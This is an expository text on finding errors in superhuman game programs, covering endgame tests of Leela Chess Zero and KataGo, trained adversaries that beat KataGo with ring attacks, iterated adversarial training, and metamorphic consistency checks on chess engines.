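Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, with volunteers donating the computing power for its training. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested it on endings with three and four pieces. They compared a weak network, saved after 60 updates from random play, with the best one available in May 2021. The networks were rated 1717 and 3062 in self-play, so these numbers are not on the human scale. Adding up their counts for 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these error rates:

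| Network | No search | Search of 400 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. In the three-piece endings, it made 5 mistakes without search and none with it. So in this part of chess, training and search both bring a program very close to perfect play, but not completely.

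The errors were unevenly spread. In drawn endings with a queen against a rook, the strong network without search made errors in 2% of positions, nearly nine times its average rate. It also did worse at levels of difficulty that had fewer positions. With search, it erred only in positions where the consequences lay many moves ahead.

Search occasionally led to a worse move than the network would have chosen alone. In one position the network gave a winning pawn move slightly more probability than a king move that only draws, but its value estimate for the king move was too high. The search chose the king move until it had examined about 2,700 positions, when it was deep enough to find the win. In another position the network's choice was wrong, and so was the search's until it had examined about 12,000 positions.

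*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two programs' networks, without search, in endings with up to five pieces. Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, against 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Searching up to 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' errors in the endings where this was tried.

Some of the mistakes were unlike human ones. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network rarely went wrong, but 87% of its mistakes came when it was attacking the pawn. Human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king.

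The two studies also found different error rates for Leela. With a queen on each side, its network made mistakes in about 0.15% of positions in the first study and nearly 1% in the second, which used a different version of the program. Each rate applies only to one version at one setting, so neither can be quoted as Leela's error rate in general.

Both studies tested moves, and a program can choose the right move even when it misjudges the position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examines an AlphaZero program that played perfectly in a game small enough to check every legal position. Many of its value estimates were still badly wrong, and it confidently predicted a loss in some positions that were wins. Most of these errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited.

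### Exact answers in Go endings

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some late positions split into regions that don't affect each other, so mathematicians can solve each region separately and combine the answers. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo on 120 such positions, all of which White can win by half a point. A program that solves these positions exactly won all 120 games as White against KataGo, while KataGo lost 11 games as White when searching 100 positions per move.

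More search helped much less than it had in chess. In one position, KataGo's network gave the only winning move a probability of 10%, and a search of 200,000 positions never settled on it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although perfect play wins every time. Across all the puzzles, increasing the search from 100 positions per move to more than 100,000 improved results only slightly and irregularly.

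KataGo's eleven losses in 120 games show that a program can be far stronger than any human and still fail to find a win that can be calculated exactly. They don't measure its error rate in ordinary endings, because the positions derive from problems that two mathematicians devised to be difficult, and with a margin of half a point any mistake loses the game.

### A mate that Leela missed

A forced checkmate is also an exact answer, however many pieces are on the board, since anyone can check it by going through the opponent's replies. In 1987 the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed a composed puzzle to players at a tournament in Brussels. White mates in 15 moves, sacrificing a bishop and promoting pawns to pieces other than queens. Several leading grandmasters failed, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

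Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish and Leela a corrected version of the puzzle. Stockfish found the mate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after examining 60 million positions, and evaluated every White move as losing. Its network had assigned a probability of 7.4% to the winning first move and 15.8% to a capture, and the search then spent 92.5% of its effort on the capture. Leela's search was very efficient once Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, finding the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

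That test is five years old, and it is unclear whether current versions of Leela still miss the mate. Anyone could check, because the program is free. Zhou and Riis give other chess positions that Leela has trouble with, where the winning move depends on whether a count is odd or even, as in Nim. Puzzles like these prove that particular errors exist but can't show how common such errors are, because people choose the puzzles for being difficult.

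### Where the exact answers stop

Exact checks are not possible for the openings and middle games of chess and Go. Chess begins with 32 pieces, and the tables cover positions with at most seven. In small games, testers can check a program from the first move, as Jones did in Hex. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) does the same for Connect Four and for Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar whose last piece is poisoned. An AlphaZero program fell short of perfect play, but additional guidance during training brought its moves much closer to the exact answers, especially in Chomp. AlphaZero's usual training signal may therefore be part of the problem.

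Even in a solved ending, a program can make no mistakes by this measure and still not win. If every move preserves a won position but makes no progress, every move counts as correct, and the game ends in a draw under chess's fifty-move rule. Leela can avoid errors in solved endings by looking up the answers in a tablebase during play, so its error rate there is useful mainly as a clue to how well it learned the rest of chess.

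A program's play in endings may be a misleading clue to its overall strength. Endings have fewer pieces, and a search can often reach the final result, so a program may play them much better than a crowded middle game. The larger Oware networks got better at endings while getting worse elsewhere, so a test that used only endings would have suggested they were improving overall.

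## Can a trained opponent find weaknesses that ordinary games miss?

When exact answers aren't available, researchers can look for a program's errors by training a second program to beat it. They freeze the first program so that it stops learning, then have the second, called a *trained adversary*, play against it many thousands of times, rewarding the adversary only for beating that program. If the adversary finds a reliable way to win, the first program has a weakness, even if no ordinary opponent has found it.

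### What an adversary's wins measure

A policy's exploitability depends on its best response, which nobody can compute for a game as large as Go. But no adversary can do better than the best response, so any adversary's results give a lower bound:

exploitability ≥ result of perfect play − policy's result against the adversary.

The rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock too often loses 0.25 a game to an opponent who always plays paper. An adversary that has only partly learned this might play paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. It would gain 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15 a game, so we would know only that the exploitability is at least 0.15, when it is really 0.25.

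If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who take each colour equally often would average 0.5 each. A policy's exploitability is how far its average falls below 0.5 when it faces the opponent best able to beat it. A policy that wins only 3% of its games against an adversary, taking each colour equally often, has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues looked for two signs of a real weakness besides a high win rate, which a program can get just by training for longer than its opponent. The trained opponent (the "adversary") should need much less training than the program it beats (the "victim"), and it should lose to players whom the victim beats easily.

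### Why finding nothing proves little

Lisý and Bowling used an early form of this method, called local best response, to show how exploitable the poker programs were. Local best response works out which cards the opponent might hold, looks a short way ahead, and evaluates the result with a simple rule made for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a network trained against one particular opponent, so their method, approximate best response, also works in other games. During its search, the adversary predicts the opponent's replies using the opponent's own policy.

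They first tried it on two small games where a computer can also find the exact best response. The trained network found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a much larger simplified poker game, they compared it with local best response on deliberately bad policies whose exploitability is known:

| Policy under attack | Found by approximate best response | Found by local best response |
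|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost entirely. Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because its built-in rule assumes exactly that kind of opponent. Timbers and colleagues also point out that, in the earlier poker results, an attacker that could only fold or call sometimes won more than one that could also raise, even though the second attacker could have made the same choices as the first. Measured exploitability therefore depends on the attacker as well as the policy.

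In chess, Timbers and colleagues saved copies of their own AlphaZero-style program during training and attacked each one separately. The adversary learned to exploit a copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The later copies were still beatable, since even the full program with search could not beat Stockfish above level 5 of its adjustable strength settings. According to the researchers, the adversary failed against the later copies because it started from random play and never won, so it had nothing to learn from.

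Suppose a beginner's random moves beat a program once in a million games. At that rate, an adversary has only about a 10% chance of winning even once in 100,000 training games. It may finish training without a win, even if a better attacker could beat the program every time.

The same method succeeded against their Go program. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% when that program used no search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. But the exploit relied on how computers score nearly full boards, so it was unclear whether a strong Go program would also make mistakes that human players would recognise.

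### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary could make only legal moves. During training, it could give KataGo's network any position and see the move probabilities and value estimate, but not the numbers inside the network that produce them. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

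The researchers trained the adversary with a version of AlphaGo Zero's loop in which it played against KataGo. They trained it only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. In its search, the adversary chose its own moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network.

To avoid the problem that Timbers and colleagues had in chess, the adversary started against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually it played against KataGo with more and more search. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its network had to predict things besides the winner, such as who would own each point of the board.

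The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for a large area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones, though human players would treat those stones as dead. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

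A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, won without using the scoring rules:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on an expensive home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. That figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but the true rate is above 57% with 95% confidence.

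The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, and searching more didn't help it. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's by the original estimate, or 10% by a later one based on a higher figure for KataGo's training.

### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups the opponent can capture.

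The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points beside it. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which opens up empty points next to the ring. A human amateur would easily do this, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the entire ring and the game.

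For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's search doesn't help enough, because the search relies on a network that keeps evaluating the ring as safe. This is what Silver calls a delusion, an error that affects a whole kind of position.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the error inside the network. They compared positions that contained a ring with nearly identical positions in which one changed stone broke the ring. The network's calculations were similar up to its 25th layer, then clearly differed in a few parts of the 26th. When KataGo's developers later trained the network on ring positions, the largest changes were in mostly the same parts. The researchers therefore found where the network treats rings differently, but not exactly which calculation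 goes wrong.

### People who learned the attack

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network rather than their own. It also loses to most amateurs, and an ordinary player that weak would have almost no chance of winning a single game against either program.

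An expert Go player on the team then studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people were running on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move.

He won after giving the KataGo program nine extra stones at the start. Shin Jin-seo, playing normally, needed two extra stones from KataGo to win their 2026 match. Human players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

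KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses before, although a person could learn a method of doing so from a set of game records.

OpenAI's 2019 test of OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, shows the value and limits of using many human opponents. The program had just beaten OG, the reigning world champions, when OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days in April. By OpenAI's count, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and its 42 losses came against only 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it. This is good evidence that ordinary teams could not easily find a winning method by chance.

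The program's overall win rate could hide an exploit that only a few teams had found. If one team had found a perfect exploit and won ten games out of ten, the overall win rate would have fallen by only about 0.14 percentage points. Each team's results over time would be more informative. Human teams also had just a few days, and could not query the network or play it thousands of times, as a trained adversary can. A program that withstands human attackers may therefore still have a weakness like KataGo's.

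### A cycle with an amateur in it

The adversary plays Go poorly. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, and even novices beat it. KataGo easily beats those novices, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

No set of Elo ratings can fit the results among KataGo, the adversary and an amateur. Suppose KataGo is rated 2,000 points above the amateur. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would put the adversary 2,600 points above the amateur. At that gap, the amateur should win about one game in three million against the adversary, but the amateur wins most of their games.

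This result is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top model of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rarer as players get stronger. They support the model with strategies sampled from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of a xiangqi (Chinese chess) program, also found the most non-transitivity at middling ratings in more than 10,000 online games. If this pattern held for every possible opponent, a program as strong as KataGo should hardly ever lose to a player as weak as the adversary.

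Wang and colleagues present their result as conflicting with this expectation, but both findings can be right. Cycles can be rare among ordinary strong players and still exist between a strong player and a specially trained weak one, and samples of ordinary play don't include such opponents.

The spinning top narrows to a point at perfect play, because a perfect Go player never loses a game it could have won. KataGo's losses are therefore also a sign that it is further from perfect play than one might expect from its rating.

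KataGo's training site reports more than two million rating games, played among a variety of networks partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects in the ratings. But all of these opponents are KataGo networks, so none is likely to try to surround a ring of stones.

### More training positions

KataGo's developers began to correct the weakness in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move.

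Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the corrected networks. It began to win again, taking 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo searched 100,000. It still attacked rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with later networks and two other defences. Some of them had worked on the original attack. The table gives the adversaries' training costs as a share of what it took to train the program they attacked, including any earlier adversary they started from:

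| Program under attack | Positions it searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine extra rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

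The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 one, despite five more months of training that included ring positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a different adversary against each network, so the later network may have lost more often only because its adversary learned better, not because it was easier to exploit. Each adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how often that network can be beaten.

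Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness in the December 2023 network that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but it can't because the rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider this network superhuman. It did much worse when KataGo searched more, as expected for a mistake whose consequences appear within a few moves.

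### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each of its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its ordinary play from getting worse.

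In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, searching 256 positions per move. It generally kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, trained after the ninth round of defence, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. So the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but didn't remove the weakness.

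The extra training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 positions per move, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the one that had gone through all nine rounds, which by the Elo formula is a drop of about 115 rating points. A tester who looked only at ordinary matches would have seen this decline but not the program's improvement at defending against known attacks.

All the adversaries from these rounds attacked rings. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the small group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human, since the same defence works each time, but learning to handle one version often didn't help KataGo with the next.

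### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks almost certainly all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain the losses. Such a network could learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail for a group that stretches around half the board.

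Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant points on the board. The program learned only from its own games. They estimate that it reaches the level of the top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against this transformer-based program when the program searched 512 positions per move. After more training against the program, it won 78% when the program searched 65,536. Convolutional networks therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness. The adversary's total training used more than four times as much compute as the program's, though most of that went to the earlier training against KataGo. The additional training alone used less compute than the program's own training.

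*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack had a 23.91% chance of succeeding against this network, compared with 70.44% against a convolutional one. The combined network was also the stronger player.

Those 24 games were a much easier test than facing a new adversary, because the attack was designed for KataGo and could not adapt to the new network. KataGo had learned to resist the old adversary completely, but then lost to retrained ones. The two networks had also learned from human games, so the comparison doesn't show how the mixed design would perform after self-play training.

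KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The project's site lists a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M, as its strongest reliably rated network, and its developers say on the site that problems in training are probably still limiting these networks' strength. The site reports no test of these networks against trained adversaries. The latest KataGo network with published results from such tests appears to be the one from May 2024, so nobody outside the project can say whether two more years of training and a new design have removed the weakness.

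### When could a person have done better?

An amateur can see the danger to a ring of stones, but can't play the rest of the game as well as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness to capture this difference. They imagine an observer who knows everything about a game and can choose a few moments for an ordinary player to take over from the program. The program fails if that player would deliberately and consistently turn losses into wins.

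Without the observer, an amateur wouldn't know when to step in and would have to play the whole game. The player must find the right move without hindsight, so the test doesn't count mistakes that only became obvious later. All the programs that Tseng and colleagues attacked fail this test. In the ring attacks, the player only has to capture the small group inside the ring, and in the gift attack, the player only has to keep the two stones.

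### Does self-play correct these errors?

Silver's argument implies that self-play should have corrected KataGo's error with rings, because the error makes KataGo lose games it had predicted it would win. KataGo still had the error in 2022, after training that would have taken more than 40 years on a single graphics processor of the type the researchers used.

His argument is right about errors that cause losses in training. Wang and colleagues likewise say that self-play has probably already removed the exploits that are easy to find. The error with rings survived because it rarely causes a loss in self-play, where the side that could attack a ring uses the same network, makes the same error, and so doesn't try.

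Even a very large number of training games may include few examples of a rare position. KataGo's public run has produced about 106 million games. If a ring of stones were captured in one game in a million (an invented figure), those games would include about a hundred examples. These would vary in the size of the ring and in the groups inside and outside it, and the network would have to learn each kind separately if it didn't generalise from one to another.

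Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. They suggest that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and leaves the program with a way of judging groups that works in normal games but not for rings. They haven't tested this directly, and they don't rule out that a much deeper network would avoid the problem.

Tests on earlier versions of KataGo give Silver mixed support. An attack that worked against the 2022 network also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, so most of KataGo's training had not removed this weakness. But the attack did not work well against an even earlier version, and an attack on that version did not work well against the later ones. Training had evidently removed some weaknesses, while others remained or appeared.

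The first defence supports Silver more clearly. Once a small share of its training games started with a ring under attack, KataGo learned to beat the original adversary without anyone writing a rule about rings. So trial and error can correct this mistake when the training games include it. But people had to find the mistake first and add it to those games, whereas Silver wants a program to find its own mistakes.

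A more serious problem is that the correction didn't generalize enough. A person who understands why one ring of stones is in danger can apply the idea to every ring, but KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new versions of the attack. If each correction covers only a narrow set of positions, self-correction may work at every step and still take too long to be practical.

### How far the weakness can shrink

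Silver's side can reasonably reply that a weakness can become impractical to exploit without disappearing. More search lowered the adversary's win rate in every case the researchers report, and targeted training increased the computing needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, nobody could afford enough computing to exploit KataGo. Tseng and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage, because they found a successful attack on every program they tried to defend.

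Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. If researchers could find new attacks with much less computing, they could train a program against far more of them, perhaps enough for it to recognise rings in general. But the same methods would also help anyone attacking the finished program, so the defender would have to find the important weaknesses first.

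The search for weaknesses could also be part of the original training. The work of Czarnecki and colleagues gives a reason to train with a population of different opponents, since a program that only plays its latest copy may never learn to answer other strategies. AlphaStar's league did this for StarCraft, and DeepNash used another method to avoid predictable play in Stratego. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying both approaches in Go. We can't tell from the StarCraft or Stratego results whether either method would remove KataGo's problem with rings.

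Results from smaller games are somewhat encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a self-play program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, the researchers trained separate adversaries against copies of Solly saved at different stages of its training. Adversaries gained about 1 point per round against a copy with little training, and less against later copies. Solly therefore became harder for this type of adversary to exploit as self-play continued, though a better adversary might still have found weaknesses that these missed.

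All the trained adversaries described here played against an opponent that had stopped learning, so it made the same kind of mistake every time. If KataGo kept learning from its losses, an attacker would have to find new weaknesses faster than the program corrected the old ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest this defence but have not tried it. It would make a weakness harder to use repeatedly, but the program would still lose the first few games before it learned to avoid the mistake.

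## Can errors be found without knowing the right move?

A trained adversary reveals an error by winning, and a tablebase reveals one by giving the correct result. When nobody knows a program's correct output, software testers can instead give the program two related inputs and check whether both answers could be right together.

### The test oracle problem

A tester runs a program on an input and decides whether the output is correct, using a standard called a *test oracle*. The oracle might be a table of correct answers or a slower program that the tester already trusts. Some programs have no such standard, which is known as the *oracle problem*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, counts machine-learning models among these programs. A chess program's value estimates in the middle game are a clear case, because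 no tablebase covers those positions and no human plays well enough to correct the program.

*Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, replaces the missing oracle with a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links the correct outputs for two or more inputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of an addition program, which should return the same sum for (a, b) as for (b, a). If it returns 812 for one order and 821 for the other, a tester who doesn't know the correct sum can still tell that at least one answer is wrong.

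Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the idea formally. Let f(x) be the program's output for input x. P is a relation between inputs that a person can check, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. The program is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If some inputs satisfy P but the outputs violate Q, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

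In chess, P could be "x₂ is the mirror image of x₁". We make the mirror image by swapping the colours of all the pieces, flipping the board so that White's pawns still advance up it, and giving the move to the other player. The game is the same except that the players have exchanged colours, so Q is "the two values are equal", where each value is from the point of view of the player to move.

Suppose a program values a position at +0.5 and its mirror image at −0.1. The two positions have the same true value, but the estimates are 0.6 apart, so at least one must be off by at least 0.3. In general, if two estimates should be equal but differ by d, at least one is off by at least d/2. The test doesn't show which one it is, or whether both are wrong.

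### Four checks on Leela

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (sure to lose) to +1 (sure to win). By default, Leela searched 400 steps per position, enough for superhuman play.

- *Forced move:* if a player has only one legal move, the value must be the same before and after it.
- *Recommended move:* the value should stay nearly the same after the move that Leela considers best. Fluri and colleagues allow a small change, because each move leaves a little less uncertainty about the result.
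- *Mirrored position:* the mirror image must have the same value.
- *Board symmetry:* without pawns or castling, no direction on the board is special, so rotating or reflecting the position must not change its value.

The first three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Such games rarely contain positions without pawns, so for the last check the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random, each with eight pieces. The table shows how often Leela's values differed by more than a given amount:

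| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies are rare. A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, and Leela's evaluations differed by that much in about 180 of the generated positions and 120 of the recommended-move tests. The board-symmetry failure rates are high partly because Fluri and colleagues compared seven rotated or reflected versions of each position and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail.

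In the worst cases that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0% because White could now force mate, so comparing the two estimates revealed a bad move as well as a bad estimate.

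More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Leela evaluated positions without looking ahead, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of the recommended-move tests, compared with 0.03% at 400 search steps. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 steps reduced the share of differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, and of those above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. At the 0.05 threshold, halving the share takes about four times as much search. If that trend continued, reducing it from 6.5% to 1% would take about 35 times as much.

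### Is an inconsistency a fault?

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an evaluation formula written by human experts. They gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which was 81,000 positions for the neural version and 4.1 million for the handwritten one. The two were then about equally strong, but their values for mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% and 1.4% of cases respectively. When the handwritten version searched only 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 4.5%. The amount of search therefore explains most of the difference, and playing strength is a poor guide to consistency. (The rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish treats a very likely win as a certain one.)

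Other researchers doubt that such inconsistencies matter. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish, and they got the same results under the same conditions. But the earlier study had included random positions and checkmate puzzles, and Stockfish had looked only five moves ahead for each player. Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper on positions from real games. For every position they studied, the inconsistencies disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

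Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Transforming the board changes where the search starts, and this changes the results because Stockfish can't examine everything. They consider this a feature of the search rather than a bug, and conclude that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

Their example shows that the differences can still be large at twice the original depth. Searching 20 half-moves deep in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead, a slight advantage. In the mirror image it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead, a decisive advantage, although the two leads should have been the same.

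The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the test. Stockfish's developers want it to win games, so they have nothing to fix if an inconsistency disappears in a normal search. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a particular value estimate still has reason to care about the inconsistency, because 0.66 and 2.17 can't both be right, whatever caused the difference. The replication shows that a failure rate can be interpreted only alongside the amount of search and the kind of position, as with Leela's error rates in endings.

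The relation must also be true. One relation in the earlier study assumes that replacing a player's rook or bishop with a queen can only improve that player's position. This is nearly always right, but it fails when White has a king on c5 and a rook on b6, and Black, to move, has only a king on a8. With the rook on b6, Black must move the king to a7, and White goes on to win. If the rook is replaced with a queen, Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate and a perfect program would fail the test. Fluri and colleagues chose relations that always hold, accepting that they might find fewer errors, so that every large violation would be a real error.

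### Making the task easier

Metamorphic relations can also test whole sequences of moves. In many games, a program sometimes fails because it was already too late to succeed. A crash in a driving game is not a mistake if every possible action would have led to one, but a tester would seem to need the best possible policy to know that.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, find errors without knowing the right move by comparing a situation with an easier one. They call situation t a *relaxation* of situation s if, for every policy starting from s, some policy starting from t succeeds whenever the first one does. If the program succeeds from s but fails from t, it could have avoided the failure.

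In a small example, a car starts on square 1 in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. Each turn it moves forward one square and can change lanes as it does so. Parked cars block square 3 on the right and square 5 on the left.

1. The tester runs the program in this situation. It stays right for square 2, moves left for squares 3 and 4, returns to the right for square 5 and gets through.
2. The tester removes the parked car from square 5 on the left. This can't make any route more dangerous, so the new situation is a relaxation of the old one.
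3. The tester runs the program again. This time it stays in the right-hand lane and hits the parked car on square 3.
4. The route from the first run would still have worked, so the crash was avoidable and the program has a fault.

The tester did not need to know the best route. If the program had crashed in both runs, the test would not have revealed an error, because the crashes might have been unavoidable. For example, every policy crashes when both lanes are blocked at square 3.

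The same reasoning works when chance is involved. Let F(s) be how often the program fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest failure rate that any policy could achieve there. If the program does worse from the easier situation t, then

F(t) > F(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t).

The tester observed the first step, the second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the third follows from the definition of a relaxation. If the program fails 10% of the time from s and 30% from t, the best policy fails at most 10% of the time from t, so at least 20 of the program's 30 percentage points of failure from t are avoidable.

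Go also has a natural relaxation, which is to increase the bonus points White gets for moving second. This makes it easier for White to win. Suppose a program playing White wins from some position with a bonus of 5.5 points but loses from the same position with a bonus of 6.5, against an opponent that makes the same replies to the same moves. The program could have won the second game by repeating its moves from the first, so it made a mistake somewhere.

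Eniser and colleagues could calculate the correct answers for a two-lane driving game called Highway, so they could measure how many faults their method misses. The method had found an average of 553.2 faults by the end of testing, compared with 588.7 for the exact calculation. Some of the 553.2 may be due to luck, because the researchers estimated each failure rate from only 50 runs and compared each situation with up to 500 harder ones. A stricter version of the test holds the random events fixed, so the program either crashes or doesn't. This version found 71.2 of 79.8 faults, or 89%.

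They also tested a program that lands a spacecraft on the moon. They searched for ways to avoid its crashes and found that at least half were unavoidable, so a crash alone doesn't show that the program made an error.

In these experiments, people decided which changes made each game easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for planning problems with a complete formal description. Its tests found faults much faster than existing methods, which search for a better solution to each problem.

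### Searching for situations where a program fails

Testing a relation reveals an error only if the program misjudges at least one of the positions tested. The simplest approach is to generate positions at random, but a strong program judges most of those correctly.

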